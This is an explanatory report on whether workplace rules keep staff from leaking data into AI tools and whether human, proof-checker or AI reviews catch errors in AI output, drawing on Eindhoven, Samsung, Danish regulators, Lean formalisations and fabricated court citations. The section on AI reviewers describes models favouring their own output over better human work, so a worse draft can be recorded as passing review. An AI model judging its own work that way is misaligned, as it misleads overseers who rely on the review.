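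## Do rules on what staff enter into AI tools prevent leaks?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many employers and governments have written rules about what their staff may type into it. In the invented office described earlier, a ban on entering secret documents saved a lot of money, but the example assumed that everyone obeyed, which real staff do not always do. In December 2026, after a series of reported leaks, Denmark's data protection authority concluded that internal guidelines are often not enough on their own. Technical barriers probably prevent more leaks, though there is little evidence on how many more.

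### What the rules say

Most rules list kinds of information that staff must keep out of AI tools. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* contains an early and simple rule of this kind. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency wrote *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* for officials and *Managing access to public generative AI tools* for their employers. The private British digital agency dxw wrote *AI usage guidance* for its own staff.

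| | What staff may enter | Which tools they may use | What they should do about outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British officials** | Nothing sensitive or personal | Generative AI tools in general | Use the tools cautiously |
| **Australian officials** | Information classified up to OFFICIAL, but nothing personal and no one else's copyright material | Public tools, though agencies should give priority to ones assessed for security | Understand the tools' limitations and use good judgement |
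| **Digital agency staff** | Nothing sensitive, confidential or proprietary unless they are sure the tool will not log it | On client work, only what the client's restrictions allow | Never rely on AI as the only source, and write most of any text that clients see |

OFFICIAL is Australia's label for routine government information, and the next label up is OFFICIAL: Sensitive.

The agency's rule about text for clients limits where AI writing may go, but it doesn't require anyone to check that writing. The agency makes an exception for short summaries, such as a programmer's note describing a code change. An AI tool may write most of these if someone reviews them carefully.

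The UK government has since added to its early guidance by publishing an AI Playbook, which has a longer section on using AI safely. In May 2025, it also launched an online AI Knowledge Hub for officials, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Individual departments set different limits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial intelligence security policy* requires staff to get a governance board's approval before they enter personal data, unpublished code or anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Defra, the environment department, sets its limits by tool. It has approved GitHub Copilot and several other tools for programmers, but staff may enter only published information into ChatGPT or Google Gemini. An Australian official could therefore paste a routine, unpublished agenda containing no names into ChatGPT,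 but a Defra official could not.

Gemini is also the approved tool for analysts who work on GOV.UK, the British government's website. According to *Using AI for analysis in GOV.UK*, their organisation pays for Gemini and has an agreement that the supplier does not keep the data. One department treats Gemini as a risk and another as the safe choice, probably because their contracts differ.

Any rule about content can be broken by accident. The same analysts' datasets sometimes contain personal details even after colleagues have tried to remove them, so someone who sincerely tries to follow a ban on personal data may still upload some.

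### Bans on named suppliers

Some governments ban particular suppliers. The US Department of Homeland Security's October 2026 order against DeepSeek also covers other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. In February 2025, Amsterdam banned its civil servants from using generative AI such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Midjourney for work. According to NL Times' *Amsterdam bans city workers from using Generative AI* (2025), the city feared propaganda and hate speech, so leaks were not its only concern.

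A ban on a supplier is easy for staff to understand, and the IT department can block the supplier's website. Such a ban makes sense if the governor is worried about who receives the data, such as a company in a rival state. It does less to keep the data in the office, since an official who cannot use DeepSeek may paste the same file into another chatbot. Amsterdam avoided this problem by banning the whole category of tools, but its staff lost whatever help the tools gave them. A ban that covers applications built on a supplier's model is harder to enforce, because users often cannot tell whose model an application runs on.

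### From a written rule to a scan of outgoing data

Writing a restriction down and trusting people to follow it is the weakest way to enforce it. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, advises employers to name the permitted tools, explain how staff may use them, list internal alternatives, say whom to ask when in doubt, and state the penalties. Even a clear rule leaves the decision to a busy employee. According to Computable, the Dutch data protection authority has found that staff often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. At one telecoms company, an employee entered a file that included customers' addresses into a chatbot.

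Heavier penalties may make people more careful, but Westhoeve warns that staff who fear punishment for every mistake may hide their mistakes. An employer that doesn't know someone uploaded a document cannot ask the supplier to delete it.

Training helps people who would follow the rule if they understood the risk. Lintermans, in *Privacy and LLMs*, recommends a ten-second check before pasting anything, and replacing names, addresses and case numbers with placeholders. Lintermans co-founded a company that sells such training, but the advice is sensible. Employers can also remind staff with splash screens, which appear when someone opens a tool, as the Digital Transformation Agency suggests. Placeholders work well for an ordinary letter but less well for an account of a foster child with a rare illness, because the details may identify the child even without a name.

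An employer can also provide an approved tool whose supplier promises not to keep the data. Staff then have less reason to use other tools, and pasting a document into the approved one does less harm. But the employer usually cannot inspect the supplier's computers to confirm that it keeps the promise, and the promise may not cover all the data. The IBD (2025), which advises Dutch municipalities on information security, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, collects some data for Microsoft whatever privacy settings users choose for diagnostic data.

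Copilot can also search an organisation's emails and chats, so it may show an employee something that a colleague forgot to restrict. Microsoft offers software for labelling documents and controlling who can open them. According to the IBD, the software takes a lot of time and effort to set up, and most municipal organisations do not use it.

Blocking AI sites is stronger than a rule alone because it also stops people who forget or ignore the rule. The employer sets its computers or network to refuse connections to certain sites. An employee can still photograph a page with a private phone and send it to a chatbot. The employer also has to update a list of banned sites whenever a new tool appears. Allowing only approved sites avoids this but blocks many harmless ones.

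The strongest of these measures is *data loss prevention*, software that examines text and files as they leave and blocks or records any that match a pattern. Dutch citizen service numbers, for example, have nine digits and follow a rule:

1. Multiply the first eight digits by 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and add up the results.
2. Subtract the ninth digit.
3. If the total is a multiple of 11, the number may be a citizen service number.

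The number 111222333 passes because its total is 66. Only about one in 11 random nine-digit numbers passes, so the software can rule out most order and invoice numbers. But it would miss a page about a child's home life that contained no such number.

Scanning software that looks for less regular patterns, such as names or medical terms, will raise false alarms. Suppose staff send 10,000 messages a month to AI tools and 200 contain personal data. If the software catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it raises 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones. With nearly three quarters of the alarms false, staff may start ignoring them. The software also misses the other 20 messages that contain personal data and everything staff send from their own phones. Because it scans what employees write, the employer also has to justify its use under privacy law.

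### Samsung's ban and its reversal

In 2023, Samsung staff leaked internal source code through ChatGPT. The company then banned generative AI tools from its computers, tablets, phones and internal networks. TweakTown notes that the ban did not cover personal devices, though Samsung asked staff not to enter company information into any AI tool. Employees who exposed its intellectual property could lose their jobs. By 4 May, Fortune (2023) was reporting a revised memo in which the company said it would discipline employees who broke the rules.

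Samsung now takes a different approach. Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools* reports that the company's Device eXperience division, which makes phones and televisions, decided to let staff choose between external tools including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from 12 June 2026. According to AI News, Samsung is also introducing ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version with data, user and access controls, for work such as software development, marketing and manufacturing.

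The reversal does not prove that the ban failed to stop leaks. Samsung may have decided that the ban was no longer worthwhile once suppliers offered better protection. When it imposed the ban in spring 2023, it could not have chosen ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched that August. AI tools have also become much more useful for programming, so staff lose more under a ban.

### What Eindhoven found

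The Dutch city of Eindhoven discovered its leaks by analysing what its employees uploaded to public AI websites from 23 September to 23 October 2025. Lintermans, citing a letter to the city council, reports that staff had uploaded "many files" containing personal data about residents and colleagues, but does not give a number. The files included CVs, internal reports and records kept under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on help for children and families. Most came from social services, so some of the people affected were probably among the city's most vulnerable residents.

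The city reported the leak to the Dutch data protection authority on 23 October. It blocked ChatGPT and other public AI websites, and allowed staff to use only Copilot inside the city's secured environment. It also tightened its monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files.

The city could not determine how much its staff had uploaded before those 30 days, so it could not personally inform the people affected. A resident whose file a social worker pasted into ChatGPT in, say, June 2025 may never find out. The block could only prevent later leaks of this kind.

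The authority had already placed Eindhoven under intensified supervision in March 2023, after signs that the city was breaking data protection law, for example by reporting leaks late or not at all. It ended that supervision in October 2025, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Intensified surveillance at Eindhoven municipality terminated* (2025). The city reported the AI leak that same month, so two and a half years of supervision had evidently not kept residents' files out of chatbots.

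Westhoeve attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience rather than malice, and presents the case as a warning about using AI without a policy. If so, the Eindhoven case shows what happens when staff can use any chatbot, but is weaker evidence of whether a clear rule would have stopped them.

### Leaks in organisations that had rules

Denmark provides a better test of these rules. On 1 December 2026, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, published *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI*, a notice about leaks that companies and public bodies had reported to it. The notice describes staff who broke internal guidelines by uploading documents to AI tools or pasting in personal data about citizens. Some used tools that their employer had banned, while others entered prohibited personal data into permitted tools.

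Most of these organisations had leaks even though they had written guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them, which are the two weakest means of enforcement. Datatilsynet now wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical measures where possible. It also wants them to check that their measures work, for instance by logging how staff use AI and doing spot checks.

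Datatilsynet had also investigated the municipality of Kerteminde after press reports about its use of AI. The municipality had limited general access on its computers to one AI tool, and forbade staff to use it for personal data or for deciding cases. It had also assessed the risk that staff would break these rules. Datatilsynet closed the case without further action, but reminded the municipality that it needed suitable measures against accidental use of personal data, including technical ones if necessary. It reasoned that instructions and prohibitions are generally not enough to protect the people whose data is at risk.

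The notice does not show how often rules fail, because organisations report leaks to Datatilsynet but not the times when employees followed the rules. Guidelines may prevent most leaks, and Datatilsynet may have seen only the rest. But an organisation that cannot accept even a few leaks should not rely on guidelines alone.

The spot checks that Datatilsynet recommends can miss many leaks. If a manager reads 300 of an office's 10,000 monthly prompts at random and finds no personal data, about 100 prompts a month could still contain some, by the 3/n rule (3/300, or 1%).

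### What staff admit

Surveys can pick up leaks that nobody reported. One of the largest, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The sample included more than 32,000 workers. Of the employees, 58 per cent said they intentionally used AI at work, and almost half admitted to using it inappropriately, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Melbourne Business School also reports that 48 per cent of employees in Australia who use AI admitted breaking company policy with it.

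The 48 per cent covers any use of AI that breaks company policy, so it is not a leak rate. Uploading sensitive information to a free public tool is only one example. An employee who once used a banned chatbot to polish a harmless email counts the same as one who uploads client files every day. The true share of rule-breakers could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit breaking the rules or may not know that they did. KPMG sells advice on AI and may benefit if employers worry about it, although university researchers led the study.

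The survey does suggest that disobedience is common, and that the Danish leaks were not the work of a few unusually careless people.

### Bans and approved tools

Critics say bans lead staff to hide their use of AI. Lintermans writes that banning AI completely rarely works because people find workarounds. The Danish reports partly support this, since some staff used tools their employers had banned. But a ban can still prevent some leaks, even if it hides others.

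Suppose an office's staff make 100 harmful uploads a month on its computers. The office then blocks the AI sites, and its log shows no more uploads. If staff make 20 of those uploads on their own phones instead, the block has prevented 80 leaks and hidden 20. There would be far fewer leaks, although the critics would be right that the log had become misleading. For the block to do more harm than good here, a hidden leak would have to be more than five times as harmful as a visible one. That could happen if the office used to find uploads quickly and get the supplier to delete them, but it seems unlikely if the office never looked at its log.

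Supporters of approved tools reply that employers do not need a strict ban if they give staff good tools. Samsung seems to have accepted this argument. Eindhoven accepted it only in part, providing Copilot but blocking the alternatives. The Danish leaks through permitted tools show that approval alone is not enough, but those tools were publicly available and staff were not supposed to enter personal data into them. If a contract allowed staff to enter personal data, many such leaks would become permitted use. Part of any fall in reported leaks would therefore come from the change in definition, though residents would be better off if the supplier protected their data properly.

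Dutch cities disagree about whether Copilot offers enough protection. Amsterdam stopped a Copilot trial in February 2025, after a privacy assessment for the Dutch central government found that organisations could not yet use it in compliance with the rules. *Municipalities reconsider deployment of Microsoft Copilot* (2025), from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, advised each municipality to decide whether the risks outweighed the benefits. Eight months later, Copilot was the only AI tool Eindhoven still allowed.

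An approved tool gives staff less reason to look for another, and blocking other tools makes them less convenient to use. The two measures probably work better together than either does alone. Neither helps much if an employee wants to use a private phone, so employers still need the written rule and the training.

### What would settle the question

National statistics on leaks are not detailed enough to show whether rules work. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counts 39,407 leaks reported in 2025, nearly two thirds of which involved letters (*AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken*, 2026). Its categories include emails, cyberattacks and lost USB sticks or papers, but there is none for uploads to AI tools.

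The totals also depend on how organisations report. They rose from 25,694 in 2023 to 37,839 in 2024, but from 2024 the authority let more organisations report many leaks at once, which increased the count. Surveys of businesses can be too broad as well. ABN AMRO's *Mkb niet klaar voor nieuwe digitale risico's* (2026), a bank's survey of 777 Dutch organisations, found that fewer companies had experienced cyber incidents of any kind than the year before. Leaks through chatbots, which the bank names as one of the ways AI adds to the danger, could still have risen.

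A large employer could run a better test:

1. For a month before announcing any rule, it logs what staff send to AI tools. Someone reads a random sample to find personal data that scanning software would miss.
2. It introduces a written rule and training in half of its departments, chosen at random, and logs another month in all of them.
3. It then adds a block in half of the departments that have the rule, and measures again.
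4. Throughout, it asks staff anonymously what they enter into AI tools on their own phones.

Comparing departments would separate the effect of the rule from anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a new version of ChatGPT. If 2 per cent of uploads contained personal data without the rule and 1 per cent with it, the employer would have to read about 2,300 uploads from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The employer would need more if a few people made most of the uploads. It should also count the harmful uploads per employee, because a rule may lead people to use AI less without making them more careful when they do.

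Eindhoven has a month of data from before its block. It could get a rough comparison by repeating the analysis and asking staff about AI use on their phones. But without unblocked departments as a control, it could not be sure what caused any change.

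## Do checks catch the mistakes in what AI tools produce?

A mistake in a letter, unlike a leaked file, does no harm if somebody notices it before the letter is sent. Computers can check some outputs almost perfectly. People are much less reliable, even when they know checking is their job. In a 2025 experiment, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages missed about two thirds of the errors researchers had planted.

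### Factors that anyone can multiply

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. RSA-896 is a 270-digit product of this kind, set as a public challenge. On 19 September 2026, an Anthropic researcher factored it with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which have 135 digits each. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 30 years of work for a single graphics processor.

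Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. By hand this takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications and a lot of addition, but a computer does it instantly. Multiplying only the last three digits of each factor gives a partial check. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in the same three digits as RSA-896.

The check confirms only that these are the factors. It doesn't show how anyone found them or whether longer numbers are at risk of being factored. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that ordinary computers still cannot factor RSA-2048.

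### Proofs checked by Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that took experts months to verify. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The work took 11 days and 13 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

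Nobody has to read those lines to know that the logic holds. Lean has a small core program, the *kernel*, that only checks proofs. The tools that help write a proof must submit every step to the kernel, so according to Lean's developers, a bug in those tools does not let a false step through. The kernel has had flaws, as described earlier, which is one reason to run other checkers too.

How much a successful check guarantees also depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's reference manual puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive. It describes four levels of checking:

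| Check | What it adds | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Tick marks in the editor** | The theorem has a complete proof, given everything it builds on | The statement, and the honesty of everyone whose work the proof uses |
| **List of axioms** | No gaps or extra assumptions anywhere underneath | The statement, and the honesty of those authors |
| **Replaying the stored proof** | Nobody has slipped a theorem past the kernel with simple tricks | The statement, and that no author is a very cunning attacker |
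| **Comparator** | The proof establishes exactly the statement that a person wrote in a separate file | That person's statement, the kernel, and the barrier that isolates the untrusted code |

An axiom is a statement that a proof assumes. Trail of Bits constructed a joke proof of Fermat's theorem that received the tick marks, but the list of axioms exposed it by including one beyond Lean's standard three.

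Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof passed two external checkers, including the comparator, and that people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the theorem, also looked for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code himself and had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He found nothing suspicious in the roughly 100 lines it returned.

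### Why someone must read the statement

A proof checker does not verify that a theorem means what its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even if it has nothing to do with the real Riemann hypothesis. Someone could also redefine the whole numbers, so that a theorem looks like Fermat's but isn't. If the statement is not already in Mathlib, the community's main library, an expert has to confirm that it matches the mathematical claim.

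Checking that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend was easy for Fermat's theorem, which fits on one line and which Mathlib's maintainers had already stated and checked. It is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The classification lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and a reader has to check the definition of each. If a definition accidentally let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and Lean would still accept the proof.

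In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days and 43.1 million lines. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers some 15,000 pages. Most of the mistakes found were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but whose published proof was wrong, as Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

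Expert readers had therefore missed a faulty argument in one of the most important proofs in mathematics. But they also find serious problems. When Wiles first announced a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a gap, which he needed a year to repair.

People may still have to review a proof after it has been checked. Mathlib does not accept AI reviews. It has about 3,000 open proposals for changes, with more than 600 in the active review queue, and its human reviewers are reluctant to review AI-written code because most of the AI-written code people submit is poor. The Fermat proof is not yet in a form they would accept.

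### Citations that nobody looked up

Courts keep finding citations of cases that AI tools have made up, even though a legal citation should be easy to check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it contained 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026.

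The number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to that date. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, and does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. If he is right, the fall does not necessarily mean that lawyers have become better at catching false citations, because there are now fewer to catch.

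Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, cannot show what share of fake citations checks catch, because it leaves out those that lawyers removed before filing and those that no court noticed. Charlotin says it does not attempt to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Other trackers count differently. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) repeats a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, including some where the problem was undisclosed AI use.

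One of those 25 cases would have passed any citation check. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. Nobody can look up whether such a statement faithfully expresses the mother's feelings, so she would have had to judge that herself.

Scientific publishing has a similar problem with references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated, meaning the cited work did not exist. Moderators of preprints and journals caught only a fraction of them.

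### What lawyers must check

Professional bodies and courts have responded by spelling out a duty to verify. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that lawyers who rely on a generative AI tool without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach their duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it summarises, but lawyers must check anything they submit to a court, including the citations.

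The High Court of England and Wales was stricter about legal research in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a June 2025 judgment that dealt with two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on the client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the same duty applies when they rely on someone else's research. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to make sure people followed it.

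Some courts require lawyers to verify citations even in work done without AI. The Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal in December 2026. The lawyer denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief, and could not explain where the cases came from. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not decide how the citations got into the brief, but stressed that lawyers must verify citations whether or not they use AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings exist.

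A proposed US rule of evidence, Rule 707, would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The judge would therefore have to assess the system as well as its output, and a party that uses an opaque tool might struggle to get its evidence admitted. The federal judiciary took comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

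### Why a duty to verify was not enough

Consultants have made the same mistakes as lawyers. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report costing about A$440,000 to the federal employment department. The report reviewed the computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool. The firm also agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

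The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. But Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had not come from any particular source. A reviewer who looked up the references would have found that they were false, and would then have had to ask whether anything supported the claims. Later, in June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reported AI hallucinations in work by another large firm, KPMG.

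Ignorance of the rules does not explain all these failures. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer filed a brief with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. When told about them, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misstated what the courts had decided. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more fake cases.

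A rule about AI output also has no effect on people who do not realise they are using it. In 2026, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to an extract in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The Nebraska court's version of the duty avoids this problem because it applies to every citation, whatever its origin.

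A duty to check also doesn't make checking quicker, and time spent checking reduces the time the tool saves. Someone who skips the check saves that time immediately, while the penalty comes later, if at all. Many of the people who cite fake cases have no professional duties. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer.

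Software could check filings for invented cases. Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, builds free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. A court could run every filing through such a tool before a judge sees it, but someone would still have to read the real cases to find out whether they support the argument. AI research tools made for lawyers do not remove this need. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which such tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers.

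### What happens when people review AI output

The court cases show that some checks fail, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to insert them deliberately.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of patients' messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 2.67 of the four, and only one doctor dealt with all of them. The doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited.

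Simulated patients cannot be harmed, so doctors might take more care in a real clinic, but they might also be more hurried there. If the reviewer in the invented office described earlier caught only a third of the errors, the check would save about $6.67 per task but cost $10, so it would no longer pay for itself.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice on every case, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The average score was 84.9 per cent with the correct advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 points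 after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

This experiment measured the damage from bad advice, not how often doctors caught the mistakes, and it had no group without AI. But the doctors were misled even though they were qualified to spot the mistakes and had recently learned about the tool's limits.

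Lawyers may do better with a tool that shows its sources. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, had 127 law students complete six legal tasks, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. One tool, Vincent AI, retrieved real legal sources, while the other, o1-preview, was a general reasoning model. Both made the students considerably more productive in most tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, and work done with o1-preview contained more. The students could check the output as they liked, so the results reflect both the quality of the tool and how well they checked it.

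The best-known study of how AI tools affect working time is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. They accepted less than 44 per cent of the code that AI suggested, and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Programming tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR, which ran the experiment, reported in February 2026 that AI was probably now speeding developers up. The study still shows that people who check carefully may lose time without noticing.

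### Green's argument against human oversight

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green had predicted much of this. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued as follows:

1. These policies let agencies use algorithms that would otherwise be too risky, on the condition that a person oversees them.
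2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and explanations of its reasoning do not reliably help.
3. The policies therefore do not protect the public from the algorithm's mistakes.
4. They may even do harm, because they make a flawed tool look safe and shift the blame from those who bought or built it to the official who used it.

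Green argues that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead. Green does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

People sometimes notice errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the computer system to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also draw on information from the call and other records.

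Others reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as treating those affected with dignity or having someone who can be held responsible. It agrees with Green that adding a person does not automatically improve a system, and calls for lawmakers to specify what the person is for. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an effective overseer needs, including enough understanding of the situation, the power to intervene, and suitable intentions.

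These replies narrow Green's argument more than they refute it. Many of the algorithms Green had in mind predict things an official cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a clerk can check the date in a letter against the tenancy record. But the doctors' inbox case suggests that people often fail to use information they have, so Green seems right to demand evidence even for easy checks.

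### AI as the reviewer

A second AI system does not get bored, can read far more than a clerk, and in some tests also finds more mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's AI critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they also reported problems that did not exist. Teams of a person and an AI critic reported fewer such problems than the critics alone and caught about as many bugs.

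However, an AI reviewer may change where the human reviewer looks. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) asked 29 experts to review programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. When they had an AI review, the experts mostly looked at the code it had flagged. They found more minor problems but not a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

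AI reviewers can also be biased. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks taken from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An office that let such a model choose between its own draft and a clerk's might therefore send the worse letter and record that it had passed a review.

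Using a different company's model may reduce this bias, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 errors and miss errors independently, about four errors get past both. If the second reviewer catches only half of what the first one missed, ten get past both.

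AI reviewers are safest when a more reliable check follows them. During the Fermat project, Claude agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. If they had wrongly approved a false statement, other agents would have wasted time on it, but Lean would not have accepted a proof. A housing office has no check like Lean for a letter's tone or legal argument.

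### Measuring catch rates with planted errors

An employer can find out how well its own checks work by repeating the doctors' experiment with its own letters:

1. Someone outside the review team takes correct AI drafts, chosen at random, and puts one realistic error in each, such as a wrong date, an invented case or a misreading of the law.
2. The drafts go into the ordinary queue. Reviewers know that the office plants errors, but not where.
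3. The office intercepts these drafts after the review, so that no tenant receives one.
4. It records the share of errors that reviewers caught, separately for each kind, along with the time they took and any correct passages they changed for the worse.

If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the office could be 95 per cent confident that the true catch rate was between about 71 and 87 per cent. If the same reviewers found 40 real errors in that period, there were probably about 50 in total, of which about ten were missed. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, so the office should plant copies of mistakes that its tool has made.

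Planting too many errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Checking letters is a different task, but more than a fifth of the doctors' drafts contained errors, and the doctors might have caught an even smaller share if errors had been rarer. As AI tools improve and make fewer mistakes, reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain.

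An office that produces 1,000 letters a month could plant ten errors a month and reach 100 in ten months. It could get an answer sooner by pooling results with other offices that do similar work. It could also randomly assign each letter to a clerk working alone, a clerk with software that checks dates and citations against the records, or an AI reviewer, and compare how many errors each catches per hour of staff time.

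## Do limits on chips and computing power limit AI capability?

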